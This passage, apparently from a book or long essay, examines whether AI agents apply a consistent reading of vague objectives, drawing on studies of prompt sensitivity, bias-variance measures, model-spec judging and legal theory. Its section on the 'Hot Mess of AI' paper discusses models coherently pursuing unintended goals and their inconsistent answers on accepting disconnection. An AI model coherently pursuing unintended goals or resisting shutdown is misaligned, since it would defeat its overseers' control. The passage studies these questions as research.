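Outcome consistency can also miss a change of reading. If an agent gives two different wrong answers to a GAIA question, both runs count as failures, and so as consistent. Experiments provide better evidence about readings when they give the model all the facts, ask only whether a given phrase applies to them, and compare the model's answers with each other.

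### Nine ways to ask one legal question

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. In one insurance case, the dispute was over whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and defended doing so in a separate opinion. He argued that models learn from such a wide range of text that they can usefully predict how people use words.

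Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether a model's answers to such questions change with how the questions are asked. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers a car and any accessories in or on it, and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS unit. The model has to say whether the policy covers the loss, considering only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

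The researchers gave each scenario to GPT-4 and 14 models with public weights, in nine versions that kept the facts and the contract the same. One version asked for "yes or no", another asked for "no or yes", and a third asked whether the customer was *not* covered. Four asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement that the customer was, or was not, covered. The last two offered the answers as lettered options, with the order reversed in one of them. A model that interprets "accessory" consistently should reach the same conclusion about coverage in all nine versions, although its literal answer should change when the question is negative.

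The models' judgments often varied with the phrasing of the question, and also with the model's family and size. Purushothama and colleagues conclude that slight changes of format can produce "wildly different conclusions", which a party to a lawsuit could exploit by choosing the wording that favours its side. They also found that the models' judgments were at best a moderate match for those of 1,338 American native speakers on the same scenarios, and some models came close to people's answers only for some versions of the question. They describe an earlier experiment in which Choi produced 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and also found considerable sensitivity to wording.

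This design mostly avoids confusing a model's lack of skill with its reading of the objective. The model has no tools to misuse, and the researchers can see that its answers conflict without an answer key. The negative versions are an exception, because language models have often misread the word "not", and a model that says "yes" to both "covered" and "not covered" may have misread the question. Swapping the order of the options doesn't require the model to handle negation. If the swap changes the answer, no statement about what "accessory" means will predict the model's decision.

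The results are harder to apply to current agents. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers measured the probability that the very next word would be "yes" or "no", whereas an agent usually reasons at length before it acts. That reasoning might make its decisions more consistent, or it might create more points where two runs can diverge.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the legal scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that courts shouldn't rely on a method of interpretation unless it gives consistent, reproducible results and measures what its users say it measures. They think language models don't yet meet either requirement. A model that called every loss "covered" would meet the first but not the second. Defenders of using models this way, including Hoffman and Arbel, reply that a model only has to resist misuse better than the alternatives, which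 include dictionaries and a judge's own intuition. That may be a fair standard for choosing between tools, but meeting it wouldn't show that a model applies the same interpretation of a contract from one question to the next.

### Restating a rule and changing its examples

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) separates two ways of changing an instruction. Rhodes gave four models single conditions taken from rules and asked whether each one needed judgment or a fixed check could settle it. For example, a program can check that a company kept its logs for 24 months, but someone has to decide what "adequate" means before a program can check whether a disclosure was adequate. The 832 conditions came from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. The models were Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o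 and Llama 3.1, all at temperature zero.

The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but disagreed about most of the conditions in the regulatory texts (65 percent of those from the AI Act and 52 percent of those from FINRA). Rhodes then changed the instruction for sorting the conditions.

The rate of disagreement stayed about the same on every source when the instruction was reworded as a procedure instead of a definition. Individual models still changed between 6.6 and 16.3 percent of their answers, but the changes went in no consistent direction, so they didn't show up in the overall rate.

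Adding boundary rules and eight worked examples had a much larger effect. Disagreement fell by 31 percentage points on the AI Act and by 20 on FINRA, but not at all on the credit agent's rules. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, the models agreed on a noticeably different set of conditions. Where the models newly agreed, they were right 58 percent of the time with the original examples and 76 percent with the replacements. These accuracy figures are approximate because a language model supplied the answers that Rhodes treated as correct.

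The original examples seem to have made the models more cautious without making them better at sorting. The models newly agreed on a wrong answer for 30 conditions, and for 29 of those they said the condition needed judgment when a program could check it. Always answering "a program can check it" would have been right more often.

Rhodes also reworded the conditions while keeping their meaning. Claude Opus changed its answer on 33 percent of borderline conditions but only 5 percent of the comparison cases, and GPT-4o did so on 44 percent and 7 percent. The effect varied with the model and the type of rewording. Rewording had a smaller effect in Rhodes's study than changing the answer format had in the study by Purushothama and colleagues, but the two results don't conflict, because Rhodes kept the same two answer labels throughout.

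As in the insurance study, the models in this one didn't have to carry out any actions, so errors in execution can't explain the changes in their answers. But a refund agent faces a different question. Deciding that "unfairly" calls for judgment is easier than deciding whether a late parcel is unfair, and a model could be consistent on one but not the other.

If the result does carry over, it affects the common practice of adding examples to an instruction to make agents more predictable. The shop might add "a customer we charged twice gets a refund" or "a customer whose parcel came three weeks late gets a refund". Almost anyone would accept both. An agent that sees only the first example might still refuse the customer whose parcel came four days late, while an agent that sees only the second might grant the refund.

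## Telling a default reading apart from noise

An agent's default reading is the one it tends to apply when nothing in the context pushes it towards another. An agent can have a default and still occasionally decide differently. If it refunds a customer whose parcel came four days late in nine runs out of ten, the one refusal may be a slip. If it refunds in only six, it may have no default at all. Statisticians have a standard way to separate a decider's average behaviour from the variation in its decisions, and AI researchers have applied it to language models.

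### Bias and variance

Suppose the shop owes a customer 80 dollars. One agent pays 60 dollars in every run. Another pays 60 dollars in half of its runs and 100 in the other half. Both agents miss by 20 dollars every time, but the first always makes the same mistake, while the second's mistakes average to zero.

Bias is the gap between an agent's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. To see how they fit together, let *X* be the payment in one run, μ the average payment over many runs and *y* the correct amount. The error in one run has two parts:

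*X* − *y* = (*X* − μ) + (μ − *y*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Over many runs the product averages to zero, because payments above μ balance payments below it. What remains is

average of (*X* − *y*)² = (μ − *y*)² + average of (*X* − μ)²

or, in words, mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Both agents have a mean squared error of 400. The first agent's average payment is 60, which gives a bias² of 400, and its variance is 0. The second agent's average payment is 80, which gives a bias² of 0, and its variance is 400. The share of error due to variance is the variance divided by the mean squared error, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

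If an optimizer misreads its objective the same way in every action, the error is a bias. It shifts the average, and more runs will not cancel it.

Many tasks have only two results, success and failure. If an agent fails a question with probability *e*, then bias² is *e*², the variance is *e*(1 − *e*) and the total error is *e*. The variance share is therefore 1 − *e*, which on a single question adds nothing to the error rate. Over several questions it does add something:

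variance share = Σ *e*(1 − *e*) / Σ *e*

Of the two agents that each succeed in 60 percent of their runs on 100 tasks, the one that always fails the same 40 tasks has a variance share of 0, and the one with a 40 percent chance of failing each task has a share of 0.6.

### Thirty answers to each question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the variance share, which they call error incoherence, to study how AI systems fail. A system that consistently pursued a goal nobody intended would show mainly bias, while a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal would show mainly variance.

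They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These were frontier reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. Two of the tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (many school and university subjects), were multiple-choice. In the third, SWE-Bench, the models worked as agents repairing software, and small programs called unit tests checked whether each repair worked. The fourth was a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

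The team collected at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran the model three times with each set, so the variance there includes the effects of changing the context as well as random sampling. On the software tasks and safety questions, they ran the same prompt 30 times. A check with 100 samples showed that the averages over all questions settle after about 30 samples, though the results for a single question may not.

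On every task and for every model, the variance share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The team calls this its most robust finding. The pattern also appeared among runs on the same question. When the team split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs varied much more. Giving a model a larger reasoning allowance had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly lowering the share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

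Answers to a single question could vary greatly. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers in almost every sample. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

The effect of model size on the variance share varied with question difficulty. When the team sorted MMLU questions by how long a reference model reasoned about them, larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share than smaller ones on the easy groups and a higher share on the hardest group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

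The team found the same pattern in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The team concludes that these networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably.

### Rare errors, hard questions and model size

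In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM criticises both the measure and the conclusions of the paper, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals they oppose. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

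The arithmetic supports this objection. An agent that fails a pass-or-fail question once in a thousand runs has a variance share of 0.999 on it, even if it makes the same mistake whenever it fails.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure concerns only how error divides between bias and variance, not how much error there is or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein also thought the model in RobertM's example would be much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between instances and over time. Another author proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team revised its blog post accordingly.

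The measure helps test for a fixed reading because it shows whether a mistake recurs when another instance faces the same question. But a high share doesn't show that an agent lacks a fixed reading. An agent that applied one correct reading and made a random mistake once in a thousand runs would have a share close to 1.

More mistakes on harder tasks wouldn't be enough to produce the result about length, though some of the post's readers found it trivial for that reason. If every unit test became twice as likely to fail, the variance share would go down because the failures would be more predictable. On SWE-Bench, total error and the variance share both rose with the number of actions, so failures on the longer tasks must have been less predictable as well as more common.

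A more serious problem is that hard questions could produce both the long reasoning and the scatter, since models tend to reason for longer on them. Comparing runs on the same question deals with part of this by holding difficulty constant, but it leaves another explanation open. A short argument may lead plausibly to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then scatter more because of how the question is built, even if nothing in the model deteriorates as it reasons. An operator can still treat long reasoning as a warning sign without knowing which explanation is right.

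RobertM also argued that the paper's summary reported the size results selectively. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the variance share fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the share rose with ability in two of the paper's three settings. Those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither provides much evidence about agents in use. The evidence for language models themselves is mixed, as the authors acknowledge in their revised post, where they call the relationship "inconsistent".

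RobertM points out that a small network's bias can come from a lack of ability to reach the target, which is different from aiming at something else. Similarly, a refund agent that always pays 60 dollars instead of 80 may be applying a narrow reading of what the customer deserves, or it may be adding up the order wrongly.

### Objectives without a correct answer

All of these calculations need a correct answer, and an unclear objective may not have one. Suppose the refund agent grants a refund for the late parcel in 70 percent of runs. If lateness counts as unfair, the agent errs 30 percent of the time and its variance share is 0.7. If it doesn't, the agent errs 70 percent of the time and its variance share is 0.3. The variance itself is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases, because it depends only on the agent's decisions, which are the same.

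The shop's owner may have had an answer in mind, and a tester could measure bias against that. This measurement would combine two problems, since the owner's words may not express what the owner intended, and the agent may have misread those words. Hägele and colleagues similarly split bias into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted.

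The researchers also ran a version of the safety questions that needed no answer key. They had the models answer freely instead of choosing from a list, and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Then they measured how far the 30 answers to each question lay from their average. With few exceptions, the answers were more spread out when the reasoning was longer. This method can't separate a change of decision from a change of wording, because two refusals phrased differently also lie some distance apart.

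For an objective like the shop's, a tester can replace bias and variance with a central tendency among readings and the spread around it. The central tendency of a set of payments is their average. Readings don't have an average, since nothing lies halfway between "lateness is unfair" and "lateness is an ordinary risk of shopping", so the most common reading has to serve instead. If *q*ᵣ is the proportion of runs that follow reading *r*, the spread can be the probability that two runs follow different readings:

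spread = 1 − Σ *q*ᵣ²

Suppose 21 of 30 runs treat the late parcel as unfair and nine treat it as an ordinary risk. The central tendency is "unfair" and the spread is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. With 30 runs, the margin of error on the 70 percent is about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so the agent very probably leans towards refunds. If only 16 runs had treated the parcel as unfair, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent leans either way.

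An agent that refunds one customer in most runs does not necessarily have a default reading of its objective. A default reading must also predict the agent's decisions in other cases, and the refunds might be due to something peculiar to that customer's file.

Combining runs helps separate an agent's typical answer from the variation around it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. The shop could similarly run the agent 11 times on each complaint and follow the majority. If each run had a 70 percent chance of granting a refund, the majority would grant it about 92 percent of the time. Voting reduces noise, but it also makes the default reading more dominant, even when the shop would disagree with that reading.

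The spread can have causes other than interpretation. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, an agent that never looks for the information it needs, and an agent that has all the information but weighs it wrongly. The post proposes telling them apart by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, or by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. It predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter in long runs, but reports no data. The shop could test this by having the software repeat the objective and the customer's file at the end of the context. If the refunds then became steadier, that would mean much of the scatter came from lost information rather than from competing readings of "unfairly".

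### Broad and narrow readings in five models

The elevator conversation with GPT-4 that raised the question of shifting readings came from He and colleagues, who also looked for default readings on a much larger scale. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. One requires a response to "support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether a chatbot's response complied with a given rule. The test set held 5,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. The team used 1,000 of them to compare all 56 rules, and all 5,000 for the rules it then studied closely.

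To find a model's default reading, the researchers asked it to judge each scenario three times, once with no advice on interpretation, once with an instruction to read the rule broadly, and once with an instruction to read it narrowly. They kept only the scenarios in which the broad and narrow instructions led to opposite judgments, then checked which of the two matched the judgment the model gave without advice. A match with the broad reading counted as +1 and a match with the narrow reading as −1, so a model that matched the broad reading in 70 percent of these scenarios would average 0.4.

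This procedure doesn't need a correct answer, because it compares each model with itself. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, some more strongly than others, but the lean also depended on the rule. The models gave only broad readings of a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm narrowly. A model's average lean is therefore a poor guide to how it will read a particular rule. If an agent reads "harm" broadly, the shop can't infer that it will read "unfairly" broadly too.

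A model could also average 0.4 either by always reading the rule broadly in the same 70 percent of scenarios or by having a 70 percent chance of doing so in each one. Telling these apart requires repeated runs on the same scenario.

The team measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If a proportion *p* of the judges say that a response complies, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

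The entropy of the judges' votes is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the scenarios. This happened in more than 85 percent of scenarios for two rules, one about recognizing a right to universal equality and fair treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

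### Advice on interpretation and rewritten rules

The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions based on the practice of American courts. The narrow instruction resembles textualism, which means reading a law strictly by its words, and the broad one resembles purposivism, which means reading it in light of its aim. The other ten came from canons of construction, the more specific rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. The researchers applied each instruction to the five rules the models had disagreed about most.

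Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions for interpreting the rules. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did with the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. An instruction such as "read this narrowly" also needs interpreting, and the models may have followed it differently.

In the second experiment, He and colleagues rewrote rules instead. They simulated 12 interpreters by giving one judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, each of the 12 instructions in turn. They then picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most, and a smaller Qwen model proposed new wordings. In one version of the method, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round and the software kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, the researchers trained the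 smaller model, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text.

The table gives the best revisions and the average entropy on the 5,000 conversations. For scale, the entropy is 0.41 when 11 of 12 interpreters agree.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
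| Privacy, property, reputation and family | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | respect | contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize overall | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 percent. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

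The first three revisions, however, change what the rule requires, from a duty to do something to a duty to refrain from something. Interpreters could reasonably split on whether a chatbot's recipe for lentil soup "discourages and opposes" torture, but almost anyone would agree that it doesn't promote torture. Since the test set consists of ordinary conversations, much of the new agreement may come from cases that have little to do with the rule. He and colleagues note that forbidding approval is different from demanding denunciation, and they acknowledge as a limit of their method that a revised rule isn't guaranteed to match its author's intent.

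The shop could get the same kind of agreement by replacing "refund customers who were treated unfairly" with "refund customers whom we charged more than the agreed price". Its agents would rarely disagree, but the customer with the late parcel would never get a refund.

### Differences between models and within one model

Disagreement on a panel of different models can come from two sources. Each model may be firm in its own reading while the readings differ, or each model may vary from run to run. Suppose model *m* grants a refund with probability *p*ₘ, and the average over all the models is *p̄*. The variance of a decision from a randomly chosen model splits into two parts:

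*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + average of (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²

The first part is variation within models and the second is variation between them. Suppose two panels, each with two models, both refund half of all late parcels overall. In the first panel, one model always refunds and the other never does, so the variation is 0 within models and 0.25 between them. In the second, each model refunds at random half the time, so the variation is 0.25 within models and 0 between them. Someone who sees only one decision per case, from a randomly chosen model, can't tell the panels apart. But a shop that buys a single model will get a consistent reading if the model comes from the first panel and noise if it comes from the second.

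The experiment with advice on interpretation compared five different models, so its entropy figures don't measure how consistent any one model is. The experiment with rewritten rules used the same model for all 12 interpreters but gave each one different instructions. It measured how many readings the wording allows when someone deliberately steers the model, not how much the model's reading varies without steering. An unsteered model could choose the same reading every time even if the rule allowed 12.

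Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, compared how three more capable models applied the same document. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI models complied with it. The researchers designed the users' requests to bring two values into conflict, so the results describe hard cases rather than everyday ones.

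Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Two evaluators agreed on about 72 percent of responses on average. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If all three had flagged responses at random at their average rate of 40 percent, two of them would have agreed 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

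κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually describe 0.42 as moderate.

Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 reached different verdicts on 32.5 percent of responses. If strictness were the only difference, Claude would have flagged everything o3 flagged and more, and the two would have differed on only 12.6 percent. The figures imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5 percent of the responses and o3 alone about 10 percent.

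Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the spec rather than to oversight. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. The evaluator o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained no false statements, but Claude found one because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, a chatbot used a made-up example to explain how a bank might assess loan applicants. Claude found no violation, but o3 faulted the response for not warning that it wasn't professional financial advice.

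Each evaluator gave a reason that concerns the wording of the spec, so these verdicts are readings of it. It is less certain that they are the evaluators' default readings. On a second run, Claude might have accepted the curriculum, and o3 might have overlooked the missing warning. Repeating each evaluation 30 times and comparing the models' most common verdicts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

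## When variation counts as case-by-case judgment

If a shop's agent pays compensation for one late parcel and refuses it for another, the shop can't tell from those two decisions whether anything is wrong. The first parcel may have been a wedding present that the shop had promised for a certain day, and an agent that treated it differently for that reason would be judging well. The shop needs a way to distinguish this kind of variation from noise without a list of correct answers.

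### Four conditions

Varying decisions count as case-by-case judgment to the extent that they meet four conditions.

- Responsiveness: the decision changes when something relevant to the objective changes.
- Steadiness: the decision stays the same when only irrelevant things change.
- Repetition: the same case gets the same decision when it comes up again.
- Reasons: the reason the decider gives is what moved the decision, and the decider would apply it to the next case like this one.

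Requiring responsiveness rules out an agent that refuses every claim. Such an agent is consistent and could truthfully give "I refuse all claims" as its reason, but it isn't judging the claims.

An agent can respond to both relevant and irrelevant facts. It might consider who broke the vase but also mark down customers who spell badly. Consistency protects those customers, whom the shop has treated no better than anyone else.

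Repetition is the hardest condition to defend because human judges break it. A judge might decide a close case differently in a different month, which is a good reason to expect some variation near the boundary. But if nothing in the case explains why the result changed, the variation isn't part of the judgment, and the facts of the case can't justify the result to the customer who lost.

The condition on reasons is needed because an agent's decisions can vary in the right way for the wrong reasons. Suppose an agent approves only claims that come with a photograph. Damage that is the seller's fault can often be photographed, so the agent does well until a customer without a camera makes a valid claim. Reasons also matter for later cases. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, that a judge's stated reasons inform whoever uses the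 case as precedent.

The condition is that the decision would have been different without the fact cited, and that the same fact would decide the next case. A tester can check both from outside, so the condition works without accurate introspection, even though people are often wrong about their own reasons and judges can write an opinion after they have already made up their minds.

### Two agents that approve 55 percent of claims

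Suppose the seller is at fault in half of the shop's refund claims and the buyer in the other half. Two agents handle the same claims.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims approved | 55% | 55% |
| Approved when the seller is at fault | 90% | 56% |
| Approved when the buyer is at fault | 20% | 54% |
| Range when the same claims are reworded | 54–56% | 45–75% |

Both agents approve 55 percent of claims overall, so a manager who watches only that rate could not tell them apart. Their decisions also have the same variance, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, but it comes from different sources. Agent A's two approval rates each lie 35 points from its average, so fault accounts for 0.35² = 0.1225 of the variance, or about half. Agent B's rates each lie 1 point from its average, so fault accounts for only 0.01² = 0.0001. If Agent B sees four wordings equally often and approves 45, 45, 55 and 75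 percent of claims under them, wording accounts for 0.015, or 150 times as much as fault.

The shop could easily test this by making two copies of each of a set of real claims, one that changes only who was at fault (the courier dropped the vase, or the buyer did) and one that changes only the phrasing. With 20 claims of each kind, Agent A would approve about 18 where the seller was at fault and four where the buyer was. Agent B's tiny gap is harder to measure exactly, but 200 claims of each kind would give a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to show that the gap is far smaller than Agent A's 70.

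Agent B might be judging by something other than fault, such as how badly the customer needs the money. If so, the shop should be able to find a relevant difference between cases that does change its decisions. The fact that its decisions also change with wording would still be evidence against case-by-case judgment.

Agent A passes on responsiveness and steadiness, but the table doesn't show whether it passes on repetition. It refuses a tenth of the claims in which the seller was at fault. If it refuses the same claims every time, it may have a good reason, such as that those customers had already accepted a replacement. If every such claim has a 90 percent chance of approval, two runs agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for claims in which the buyer was at fault. A quarter of all customers would then get a different answer if they asked again. Only repeated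 runs on the same claim can show which is happening.

The table also doesn't show whether Agent A's explanations are true. If Agent A writes that it gave a refund because the shop packed the vase badly, the tester can change the file so that the shop packed it well, and see whether Agent A still gives the refund.

### A judge who tosses a coin

Suppose a judge hears the dispute over the coat and finds two readings of "unfairly" equally defensible. Under the first, a shop must keep a return period its employee promised in writing. Under the second, the published terms bind every customer alike. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose between them, then writes a careful opinion defending the chosen reading.

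Nobody could detect the coin by reading that opinion. The judge is also steady, because a customer's surname has no effect on a coin, and responsive wherever the readings agree, as they do about a customer whom the shop charged twice. Even the stated reason affected the outcome, because once the coin had come up for the promise, the customer would have lost without the employee's email.

The judge fails on repetition, since two customers with identical coats get the same result only half the time. The judge also wouldn't apply the stated reason to the next coat, because a new coin toss decides that case. An agent has the same problem if random sampling determines which of two lines of argument it follows. Each transcript can read like a competent opinion, so the randomness shows only when someone runs the case again.

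A judge could instead toss a coin once and follow the winning reading from then on. Later customers would get equal treatment and a rule they can plan around. Judges face a similar choice in ordinary law, where several outcomes may fit the existing precedents equally well (Caputo cites Dworkin on this point). The judge is then supposed to choose on grounds such as justice, policy or principle. If a coin decided instead, nobody could tell the customer who lost the first case why the other reading was better.

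### Checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin asks why legislatures don't deliberately settle disputed moral questions with arbitrary compromises, which he calls "checkerboard" laws. For example, a country divided over abortion could criminalize it for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd years.

Dworkin himself makes the case for split laws, and it is stronger than it looks. If political fairness means that each side should have influence in proportion to its numbers, a split law is fairer than one that gives the majority everything. Someone who thinks the ban unjust should also prefer a law that spares half the women to one that spares none. Dworkin compares this to a rescuer who can save only some of a tyrant's prisoners from torture. The rescuer has no reason to leave them all just because luck would decide which ones are saved.

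John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery can be the fair way to choose when people have equal claims to something that can't go to all of them. An official who doesn't know which of two readings is right can also mix them to guard against being wrong every time.

Dworkin thinks most people would still reject checkerboard laws, and that neither fairness nor justice can explain why. He attributes the rejection to another ideal, integrity, which requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles. A state with a checkerboard law violates integrity because it has to endorse a principle to justify how it treats women born in odd years, then deny that principle to justify prosecuting the others.

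His objection is strongest where nothing is scarce. If a shop has 20 equally deserving customers but money for only 10 goodwill payments, it can fairly draw lots, because it treats all 20 claims as equal and only the shortage stops it from paying everyone. The objective "refund customers who were treated unfairly" involves no such shortage, so drawing lots either denies half the customers a refund they are owed, if lateness is unfair, or gives the other half money they have no claim to, if it isn't.

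A critic can still reply that coherence is risky, since a shop committed to one reading may be wrong about every customer. Someone who cares more about limiting the damage than about principle could reasonably accept the mixture of readings. But it would be a hedge rather than judgment, because nothing in the customers' cases explains why one wins and another loses.

A checkerboard law that decides by a woman's birth year gives her the same answer every time, but it depends on something irrelevant. Tossing a coin avoids relying on irrelevant facts about her, but the answer can change with each toss. Experiments on language models have found both kinds of failure.

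### Labels, moods and ways of telling the story

The clearest example of arbitrary variation is a decision that depends on what the options are called. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025, Royal Society Open Science) used 16 formats to test several open models on 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The formats differed in punctuation, order, phrasing and whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

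Switching only the labels from cases to letters changed 20 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study. Only 12.6 percent of its answers were the same in all 16 formats. If the changes had affected scenarios at random, that figure would be about 2 percent, which is the product of the rates at which answers stayed the same after each change. Some scenarios must therefore have been much more stable than others.

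The stable choices were those with a strong reason on one side. When the only choice was between killing people and sparing them, the same model averaged 99 percent correct with the case labels and 94 percent with the letters. Oh and Demberg also selected dilemmas where the two groups differed in only one respect, and compared three answers to each. If each answer were chosen by coin toss, the three would not all match 75 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers differed on 16 percent of the choices between humans and pets, 22 percent of those between more and fewer lives, and 70 percent of those between men and women.

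Oh and Demberg read the instability as an inability to reason about moral dilemmas. The last figure has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks gender is irrelevant has no reason to prefer either group, so if the format forces a choice, the choice will be arbitrary. It is fair to expect consistent answers only where the objective gives a reason to decide one way. Where it doesn't, it is better to decline or pass the case to a person, and Oh and Demberg recommend that models decline such dilemmas.

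Irrelevant material can also come from outside the case. Some psychologists have reported that people become more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested language models for a similar effect in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half photographs. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They put a distractor in front of a moral question and measured how the probabilities of the model's answers changed.

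In dilemmas with arguments on both sides, the stories changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. They also affected clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In these cases, the small model Llama 3.2 3B became about 30 points less likely to pick the decent option after an unpleasant story. At least two thirds of that fall also appeared after neutral stories, since no model did more than 9 points worse after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. Unpleasantness mattered much more when models rated other people's conduct. Google's Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant story than after no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

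Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3 4B reason first didn't help much either. This may be because the model was predicting what the person in the story would probably do, which isn't the question Shaw and colleagues meant to ask. One of its reasoning traces includes the question of whether the person might be "in a bad mood", which would be relevant to such a prediction.

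These results probably overstate the problem for deployed agents. For three of the four model families, the tests mainly used versions with three or four billion parameters, and GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model, showed smaller effects. An answer's probability can also fall from 95 to 65 percent without changing which answer ranks first, and at temperature zero the model always gives the top answer.

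### Separating the edit from the repeat

A researcher can't attribute a changed decision to an edit without knowing how often the decision would have changed without the edit. To measure this, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran each original case three times in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Their 2,939 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

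The table shows how often verdicts changed. The plain repeats are the share of cases in which the three runs did not all agree.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain repeats) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to win or lose sympathy | 10.8% |
| The narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
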